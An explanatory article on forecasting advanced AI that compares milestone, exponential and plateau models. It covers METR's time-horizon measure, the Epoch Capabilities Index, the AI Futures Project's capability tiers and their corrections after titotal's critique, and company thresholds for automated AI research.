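# Milestone, exponential and plateau models of when advanced AI will arrive

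## What these forecasts predict and how AI capability is measured

Forecasts of advanced AI estimate when AI systems will reach stated levels of ability and how fast they will improve after that. Large investments and much of AI policy depend on these estimates, and researchers disagree widely about them, as Nguyen and Fithian observe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

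A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and the word also refers to the speed of that change. One forecaster can have a shorter timeline than another but expect a slower takeoff. For example, the first may expect AI to take over all the coding at a leading AI company by 2029 and then improve gradually for decades. The second may expect the same event in 2040, followed within months by artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

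Timeline and takeoff forecasts also differ in their evidence. Timeline forecasts can use years of measurements of existing AI systems. Takeoff forecasts concern a time when AI does the research with little or no human help, so they depend more on assumptions about how research works.

### Three kinds of forecast

A scheduled milestone model assigns a date, or a probability distribution over dates, to each of several ordered capability tiers. An early tier might be the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company, and the highest might be artificial superintelligence (ASI). The forecaster has to estimate how long it takes to get from each tier to the next. These intervals may differ, since an AI that reaches one tier may help build the next.

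An exponential model fits a trend with a constant doubling time to one measured quantity and extends it. It doesn't need a series of milestones, though its users generally pick a point on the trend that they think matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours, partly because new employees start to be worth their pay after about that long.

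Plateau models predict that growth will slow lastingly or stop. They usually use an S-shaped curve, which starts out like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. A forecaster who uses such a curve has to specify the ceiling and should give a reason for it. Chips, money or training data may run short, for example, or the remaining problems may be harder than the ones already solved. The ceiling can lie anywhere, even far above human ability, in which case AI would still pass every level on most capability scales.

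These families of models overlap. A milestone model needs some assumption about growth between milestones, so it usually includes a growth curve. Much of the disagreement is about which curve to use and what units to measure it in.

### The time horizon

The best-known measure of AI capability is the *time horizon*, from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a human expert.

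To build the measure, Kwa and colleagues first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. Next, they timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, doing the tasks. They used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, and estimated the length themselves where they had no usable human time. Then they ran each AI about eight times on each task and marked each run a success or failure. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve for each AI that relates its chance of success to the length of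 the task.

With L for the length of a task, that curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success and the fit supplies the other two numbers, h and β. When L equals h the probability is one half, whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, derives horizons at other success rates from the same two numbers; the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). An AI with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 1 would therefore have an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

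The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

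The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times also assume someone new to the problem. METR likens a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours, which someone who knew the project might do much sooner. A collection of short tasks does not count as a long one. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

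To get a trend, Kwa and colleagues separately plotted the logarithm of each AI's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the points. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates are not used in the success curves, so the exponential growth in METR's chart is an empirical finding and does not come from the method.

The word "logistic" describes two unrelated curves in these forecasts. One is fitted to a single AI and plots its probability of success against task length. It flattens at both ends because a probability cannot go above 1 or below 0. The other plots capability over the years and flattens because progress slows. METR fits the first kind to every AI it measures, including during years of uninterrupted exponential growth, so its use is not evidence for a plateau.

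METR has changed its set of tasks since 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. In November, it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

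The time horizon covers mainly software work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score for each system. A single benchmark can distinguish systems only within a narrow range of ability, because weak systems all score near zero and, a few years later, strong ones all score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking benchmarks together. If system B beats system A on an easy test, and system C beats B on a hard test that A never took, B's results on both tests are enough to place all three on one scale.

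Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of an AI on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the AI's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula is another logistic curve, and like the earlier one it does not involve time. An AI whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates AI systems of similar strength. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points. On WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks with a shallower slope, it takes about 35. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power.

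The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues had similarly found that capability on their scale tracked the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit).

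A straight line in ECI and an exponential in time horizon can therefore describe the same progress. Epoch AI reports that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. At 5 points per doubling, that rate would double the time horizon about every four months. Someone who calls progress "linear" may agree with someone who calls it "exponential" if the first is describing ECI and the second is describing time horizon.

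### Effective compute and uplift

Time horizon and ECI measure what AI development produces, while *effective compute* measures what goes into it. Effective compute is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company uses four times as much computation as before, and its new methods need only a third as much computation to get the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

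Some forecasters model capability as a function of effective compute instead of calendar time. Suppose the time horizon doubles whenever effective compute triples. While effective compute triples every four months, the horizon doubles every four months. If a chip shortage slows the tripling to every eight months, the horizon will also take eight months to double. A forecaster can therefore expect a slowdown even while assuming that the relation between effective compute and the time horizon stays the same.

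*Uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up human work, so 2x means twice as fast. Anyone who gives an uplift figure must also say which work it covers. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the whole project takes 55% of its former time, which is an uplift of only 1.8x. Uplift links timelines to takeoff because AI that speeds up AI research makes the next AI arrive sooner.

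No simple formula converts a time horizon into an uplift, because the uplift also depends on how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output (METR, 2026). Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because even if an AI needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take more labour to fix.

### Three growth curves

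Let h₀ be the time horizon today and d its present doubling time. Under exponential growth the doubling time never changes, and after t months the horizon is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Under superexponential growth the doubling time keeps shrinking. In one simple version each doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time the last one took, so that n doublings take

t = d × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

t never exceeds d / (1 − r), however large n becomes, so the horizon passes every finite length before that date. METR sees a good argument for something like this, because an AI that could do whatever people can do, at any length, would have an infinite time horizon. Other superexponential curves speed up but stay finite at every date.

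Logistic growth has a ceiling K:

h(t) = K / (1 + (K/h₀ − 1) × e^(−kt))

Setting k to 0.693/d (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2) makes the curve's initial doubling time very close to d, provided the ceiling is far above h₀. The doubling time then lengthens, at first too slowly to notice.

In this comparison, all three curves start at a horizon of one hour and a doubling time of four months, close to the 131 days that METR estimated in January 2026 for AI systems released since 2023. Each superexponential doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, so n doublings take 40(1 − 0.9^n) months. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100 hours.

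| Months from start | Exponential (hours) | Superexponential (hours) | Logistic (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 8 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 64 | 415 | 39 |
| 36 | 512 | 3.8 million | 84 |

After one year, the highest figure is 1.4 times the lowest. METR's error bars have typically extended by a factor of about two in each direction, so a single measurement at that point would not be enough to tell the curves apart. Even after two years, the exponential and the logistic differ by a factor of only 1.6. After three years, the logistic reaches about two weeks of full-time work and the exponential reaches three months. The superexponential reaches about 1,900 years and becomes infinite four months later.

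A series of measurements is more reliable than a single one, because errors in the tasks tend to shift every AI's horizon in the same direction and leave the slope unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while individual horizons changed far more. But a well-measured slope does not distinguish between the three curves, because they start with the same slope and differ in how it will change.

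Small changes to the assumptions also have little effect early on and a large effect later. Raising the logistic ceiling from 100 hours to 1,000 moves the 12-month figure from 7.5 hours to 7.9, but the 36-month figure from 84 hours to about 340. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its trend, since slight differences yield very different ceilings when the data cover only the early part of the curve. The superexponential is even more sensitive. If each doubling takes 95% as long as the last instead of 90%, the 12-month figure falls from 10.4 hours to 9.0, but the 36-month figure falls from 3.8 million hours to about 3,200. METR notes that in the AI Futures Model, a milestone forecast that extrapolates time horizons, the corresponding setting alone can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

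*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results up to GPT-5.2, compared an exponential curve, two superexponential curves and one that levels off, and found that all four fitted about equally well. The exponential reaches a horizon of 125 years in mid-2032 on average, and the faster superexponential does so in late 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reaches one month.

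## The case for milestones and how the tiers are defined

For most of the years that METR's and Epoch AI's trends cover, people wrote nearly all the code behind AI progress and chose nearly all the experiments. A curve fitted to data from those years may stop holding once AI does that work. This is the main reason for dividing progress toward superintelligence into tiers.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, sets out the argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. His research group published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. He divides AI research into coding, which covers building and running experiments, and research taste, which covers choosing experiments, interpreting them and setting the overall direction. As AI takes over the coding, research speeds up only to a point, because a company that can write any program instantly still has a fixed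 number of chips to run experiments on. Lifland recalls that in his group's model even unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15 times. Research taste is less limited by the supply of chips because it multiplies the value of each experiment, so five times the taste gets five times as much out of the same chips.

The pace of progress therefore depends on different things at different times. Until AI can do all the coding, it depends largely on how fast computing power and the research workforce grow. After that, it depends mainly on how fast AI's research taste improves. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up or slows down depending on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. A milestone model can estimate each of these separately, while fitting a single trend line requires assuming that they all produce the same slope.

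Tiers also make forecasts easier to check. Many forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do almost everything. Small changes in that definition can move the forecast date by decades. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

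A precise capability score does not solve this problem, because someone still has to decide which score matters. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predicted when AI would automate coding by extending METR's time horizon trend. They agreed on the event but disagreed about how long a time horizon AI would need to reach it. Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks and Lifland's was ten years, about 80 times as long. Because they defined the event separately from the measurement, later events can show whose estimate was closer.

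Companies and governments have a more practical use for thresholds. A company that promises to improve its security has to name a point by which the improvements will be in place, because a promise to improve "as AI gets better" is too vague to be useful. The AI company Anthropic named such points in 2023, when it defined a series of capability levels and committed to pause if it reached one without the matching safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks like this one became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

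### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The first milestone in *AI 2027* was the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic defined it as an AI that finishes coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 agents for every human research engineer it has, using 5% of its computing budget. The tasks include writing and running experiments in any researcher's field, but not deciding which experiments to run.

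For one of their forecasts, they also defined a series of steps leading up to it. The starting point is an AI that matches the best human scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. The AI must then complete software projects that take a person a month, with clear instructions and automatic tests. After that, it must do the same in codebases of more than 500,000 lines, and then without the tests and with only a vague description of the goal. Next it must work across several connected projects, and then do the work that leading AI companies actually do. Finally, it must meet the thirtyfold requirements for speed and numbers. Each step includes everything in the one before, so an AI can only reach them in order.

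In December 2025, the group released the AI Futures Model, which starts from a lower rung, the Automated Coder, and has five main tiers.

| Tier | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff and be as productive as those people would be without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Can fully automate AI research, with research taste equal to that of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher |
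| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Is twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best researcher is above the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Matches or outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

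Each tier is defined by what the AI could do if it arrived in the present day, so the standard does not rise as companies and jobs change. For TED-AI and ASI, "virtually all cognitive tasks" means 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely. The AI gets three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. A TED-AI must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once on half the country's AI computing power, but it does not have to do all of them at once.

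An AC is much weaker than a superhuman coder. It has to match the existing coding staff, whereas a superhuman coder has to match that staff with 30 copies of every person, each working 30 times as fast. Forecasts of the two are therefore not directly comparable.

### The staffing test

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the simplest version of the test for an AC, which is whether the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This test has an advantage over a benchmark because it covers the whole job, including parts that nobody has turned into a test. The engineers may still be useful when AI passes, but the company could manage without them.

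An AI can pass while still being worse than people at some of the work. Suppose it does nine-tenths of the coding 50 times as fast as the staff and the remaining tenth at half their speed. Working alone, it finishes in 0.9/50 + 0.1/0.5 = 0.218 of the time, so it is about 4.6 times as productive as the people it replaces. But if it cannot do the last tenth at all, and that tenth is essential, the company cannot operate without its engineers. The result depends heavily on whatever the AI does worst. Lifland points out that by the time an AI can do everything, it will probably be far better than people at most tasks. In mid-2026, his group's model gave a coding uplift of about 32x at the arrival of an AC in the median case.

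The main source of vagueness is the human workforce that the AI is compared with. AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether the engineers in the test may use AI. Lifland answered that they may not, and that the test ignores the disruption of removing AI from their work. Real companies have few engineers left who work without AI. A company that has let AI write most of its code might be unable to carry on without it, so its managers could truthfully say they would choose the AI even if it could not have replaced the original staff. Companies also don't have to choose, because they can keep both. An AC could therefore arrive without a clear event to mark the date, and informed observers could disagree about whether one existed.

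### The gap test

SIAR and ASI lie beyond the human range, so no group of people can serve as the standard. The AI Futures Project instead measures them in multiples of the distance between two levels of human ability. This works in any field and doesn't require guessing what a superintelligence would achieve. But a multiple such as "twice as far" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for measuring ability.

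The model's own figures for research taste show how much the choice matters. In the December 2025 version, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and a top researcher, at the 99.9th percentile, has 3.7. On an ordinary scale the gap is 2.7, and going twice as far again gives

3.7 + 2 × 2.7 = 9.1

On a scale of ratios, the top researcher is 3.7 times as good as the median, and going twice as far means multiplying by 3.7 two more times:

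3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7 ≈ 51

The model's higher figure comes from measuring the gap in standard deviations and assuming that each one multiplies taste by the same factor. A top researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median and a SIAR about 9.3. No human researcher has been that far above the median, so there are no data on whether the multiplication still holds there.

The lower end of the gap is uncertain too. Some professions admit only very able people, so their median member is close to their best. This would make ASI easier to reach in those fields. The AI Futures Project therefore imagines that everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job, and uses that group's median. This treats professions more equally, but nobody can measure the performance of this hypothetical workforce.

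How much the choice of scale affects a forecast depends on the speed of takeoff. Going from 9.1 to 51 takes about two and a half doublings, so the choice moves the date of a SIAR by five months if research taste doubles every two months, and by five years if it doubles every two years. The gap test is good enough for marking a point on a modelled curve, but it would be a poor basis for a law or a bet.

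### What sets the rungs on other ladders

Google DeepMind's 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" ranks AI by the share of skilled adults it outperforms. A "competent" AI reaches at least the median, an "expert" the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. The paper rates breadth separately, so it classes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only "emerging", the level below competent. Percentiles are clearer than the gap test, but they cannot distinguish an AI slightly better than the best human from one far better.

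OpenAI's five levels, which became public in 2024, describe roles: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The job titles are less precise than the dates, since human interns vary widely in how much they can do unsupervised.

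Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research, which the company can meet in either of two ways. One is for its models to be capable of replacing all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.

The other is a doubled pace of progress. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The new pace must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that if the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

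Anthropic illustrates "double" with an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, two years of progress would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would probably not be enough, because their labour is only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that labour would have to speed up roughly four to nine times. A company might therefore cross Anthropic's threshold while it still needs its engineers.

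Crossing the threshold requires Anthropic to obtain an outside review of any risk report on those models that it publishes with significant omissions. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

| Ladder | What sets each rung | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Replacing staff, then distance above human experts | A probability distribution for each main tier |
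| Google DeepMind's levels | Percentile of skilled adults | None |
| OpenAI's five levels | The role an AI can fill | None |
| OpenAI's research goals | A job title | September 2026 and March 2028 |
| Anthropic's threshold | Replacing research staff, or doubled progress | None |

A measure of pace avoids having to judge each ability separately, but Anthropic has acknowledged that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026, the policy described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, a reading that Anthropic (2026) ruled out in April. In July, Anthropic decided that steady progress would not count even if it would have been much slower without AI, since whatever was holding progress back might continue to offset AI's help.

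Outside reviewers have not always agreed with Anthropic about where the threshold lies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, based on models it expected to build.

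### Uneven abilities

AI systems can gain abilities in a different order from the one a ladder of milestones suggests. In preliminary 2026 results from P-Zero Research, which tests the research taste of AI systems, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on problems with checkable answers. The AI Futures Project's forecasters still expected an AC to be some way off. Claude Opus 5 had apparently gained part of what defines a SAR before meeting the definition of an AC, the tier below.

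Anthropic had a related problem with its original capability levels. In 2025, it dropped a commitment to define each new level before its models reached the previous one, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

The tiers in the AI Futures Model mark stages in a continuous process. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises gradually with effective compute. AI's research taste also improves gradually, and AI replaces the weakest human researchers first. The same equations apply before and after each tier, so capabilities don't jump when an automated coder (AC) arrives. Because the model tracks coding and taste separately, it can also represent an AI that is ahead in one of them. If taste is already strong when the last of the coding is automated, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) follows soon after.

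Despite this reply, the tiers can still introduce errors into the forecast. In the original version of the model, the forecasters first estimated how much effective compute an AC would need, then fitted the curve of coding automation to reach 100% at that point. A wrong estimate would therefore distort the path leading up to the AC. A 2026 version can instead fit the curve to estimates of present coding uplift and its growth, then use the curve to calculate when an AC will arrive.

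Uneven abilities also make tiers late indicators. An AI reaches a tier only when it gains the last essential ability, and by then its other abilities may have been speeding up research for years. A government that waited for an AC before acting could miss much of the acceleration it wanted to prepare for.

The objection is strongest against TED-AI and ASI. The AI Futures Model simulates skill at AI research and converts it into general ability using a rule that its creators call very rough. An AI that was superb at AI research but mediocre at law or management could reach both tiers in the model well before it met their definitions.

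## How milestone models put dates on the tiers

To date a tier, a forecaster has to define it and then estimate how far today's AI is from it and how fast that gap is shrinking. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic did this for the superhuman coder using two methods. The simpler one extended METR's time-horizon trend, and the other added up separate estimates for each thing that AI still lacked.

Both methods are simulations. Lifland and Jurkovic gave each uncertain number a range of possible values. A computer then picked a value from each range, calculated the resulting date, and repeated this thousands of times. This produced a distribution of dates, and the headline figure is its median.

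### Extending the time-horizon trend

The time-horizon method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven-month trend since 2019 and the 3.5-month pace since 2024. It takes about 10 doublings to get from 15 minutes to the horizon of six working weeks that Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed, and about 16 to reach Lifland's ten working years.

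They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth and 45% to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The last 10% went to a slowing curve, on which each doubling takes 10% longer. Counting from March 2025, the central values give these dates before any further adjustment:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
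|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 months, late 2028 | 29 months, August 2027 |
| Ten years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months, April 2031 | 37 months, April 2028 |

The disagreement about the required horizon shifts the forecast date by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by less than eight months on the superexponential curve, because the last doublings take so little time.

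The model then makes three adjustments. It adds about four months for the speed and cost requirements of a superhuman coder, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than the ones they have released. It also accounts for AI speeding up its own development. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and the simulation raises the speed-up gradually to that level from about 1.1 at the start. Half of AI progress in this model comes from algorithms and half from computing power, which AI does not speed up, so even at the end overall progress is only (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times as fast. With everything included, Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

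### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method because he preferred to estimate one by one the things METR's tasks leave out. A required horizon of ten years is so long partly because it has to make up for all of them.

This method starts from the date when AI matches the best human scores on RE-Bench, an average of about 1.5. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2.0, reaches that level in 2026. The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress, at 2024's pace, separate each later step from the one before. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

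| Gap (central estimate in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specific work of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
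| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland's figure for working without tests shows where such numbers come from. He first guessed that AI scores on RE-Bench would fall by the equivalent of 1 to 18 months of progress if the AI could no longer make many attempts and keep the best. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because vague real-world work is harder still, then by 10% to 50% because an AI that had crossed the earlier gaps would already have most of the skill. OpenAI's o3-mini combined these guesses into a range of 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him. The central estimate is the geometric mean of the two ends, √(0.8 × 45) = 6 months.

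The method gave medians of December 2028 with Lifland's guesses as inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. The structure was the same each time, so the five-year spread comes from the differences between their guesses.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecast and its code, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. If the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, in December 2028. That date stays the same whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs, and whether AI starts from a horizon of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

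Lifland and Jurkovic gave no range for the 10% figure and offered no measurement that favoured it over 5% or 15%. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's past data. They matched it almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in December 2025, the AI Futures Project objected to changing the starting horizon alone. It argued that an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be much further back on the curve, where doublings take longer, so the whole curve should move to a later date. The objection is fair for the nanosecond case, but AI's actual starting horizon was 15 minutes, and from there the forecast still depended heavily on the rate at which doubling times shrink, which nobody had measured.

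The forecasters also defended acceleration and said they should have given it more than 45%. Their main argument starts from METR's point about infinite horizons, which no exponential curve reaches. They added that very long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and catching mistakes. These skills carry over between projects, so going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should take less progress than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks, which depends more on scattered specialist knowledge.

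The argument from infinite horizons works only if length means human working time. Some people think of a horizon as the number of steps in a task, and there is always a task with more steps. Even on the forecasters' definition, the argument shows only that doublings must take less time at some point, which may not have come yet. Lifland tried to find out when by estimating how hard various doublings would be, before checking what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that the curve was too steep at short horizons and that strong acceleration would begin at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He could not find a better curve that was equally simple, so the next model kept this one, but with each doubling taking 8% less time than the last instead of 10%.

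titotal's most productive test was to run the simulation backwards. In 2022, according to the code, AI assistance multiplied the speed of research by about 0.6. That is impossible by definition, since 1 means no AI help at all. The cause was a programming error. Lifland had meant the part of the speed-up above 1 to grow at a steady rate, but the code applied the growth to the whole number. Halfway to a superhuman coder, this makes a large difference:

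as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Correcting the error moved the median nine months later. The forecasters also conceded that the simulation had never used the S-shaped curve for RE-Bench. It used date ranges that each forecaster had chosen by hand, and they agreed that the RE-Bench step had little purpose. They acknowledged that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model and contained a separate error. They also withdrew an argument that shorter delays between training and release supported acceleration, which titotal had shown to be backwards.

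The corrections, along with changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The forecasters' general defence was that people have to make plans that depend on when advanced AI will arrive, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. The episode gives this some support, since titotal could find the error only because the guesses and the code were public. But the median moved 27 months when critics checked the work, so the original forecast was not precise enough to separate 2027 from 2029.

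### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced both methods. Instead of extending a trend along the calendar, it simulates what drives the trend. One driver is software efficiency, S, the part of effective compute that comes from better algorithms. It grows through research, and AI does a rising share of the research. In simplified form, the central equations are

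research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

Experiment throughput is the rate at which a company can run experiments, and it depends on both coding labour and chips. The number β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. As S rises, the same effort produces less growth.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The model plots METR's time-horizon trend against effective compute instead of dates, then extends it to the time horizon that an Automated Coder (AC) would need. Lifland put that time horizon at about 125 years, which at least one colleague thought excessive. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 100% at AC. Extra coding labour brings diminishing returns because much of it has to run in parallel, so 100 times as much labour is about equivalent to the same coders working 10 times as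 fast.

The second stage runs from the AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Its length depends on how much automated coding has sped up research, how good AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves as effective compute grows.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. In Lifland's median case, research taste improves slightly too slowly to keep progress accelerating. With taste alone, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings get shorter. Some runs therefore go from a SAR to superintelligence in months, while in others progress slows until more chips are available.

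The model has 33 parameters. Its creators acknowledge that only some of the values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. These are some of the most important:

| Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Present time horizon and its doubling time | METR's measurements |
| Growth of computing power and staff | Past growth, then a projected slowdown |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | How fast AI passed through the human range on other skills |
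| Time horizon that an AC needs | Judgement |
| How much each doubling of the horizon shortens | Judgement, with a rough check against past data |
| Research speed with unlimited coding labour | Judgement, with a 90% range of 2x to 201x |
| Research taste of the first AC | Judgement |

The data mostly cover AI's current capabilities and how fast they are improving. How much further AI must improve to reach each tier is mostly a matter of judgement, and more measurements of present systems won't do much to settle it.

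### Why the coding milestone moved three to five years

With every parameter at its median, the old time-horizon method had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model put it in December 2031, about five years after the superexponential date. The AI Futures Project's forecasters attributed about two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. They attributed about one year each to slower projected growth in chips and staff, counting chips for experiments as an input to research, and revised parameter values, mostly for the time horizon.

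Under the old method, if AI doubled the speed of software research and then stopped improving, software would keep progressing twice as fast forever. In the new equations, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate of software efficiency, S, at first, but the rate falls back to its original level once S^β has doubled. If β is 0.5, that happens when S has quadrupled. The old method also overestimated how much AI would help along the way, and the programming error caused about half of that overestimate.

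The forecasters attributed about 0.6 years of the five-year shift to time horizons growing more slowly than they expected, and most of the rest to better modelling. Because little of the shift came from new evidence about AI progress, the forecast may move again when someone finds another omission in the model.

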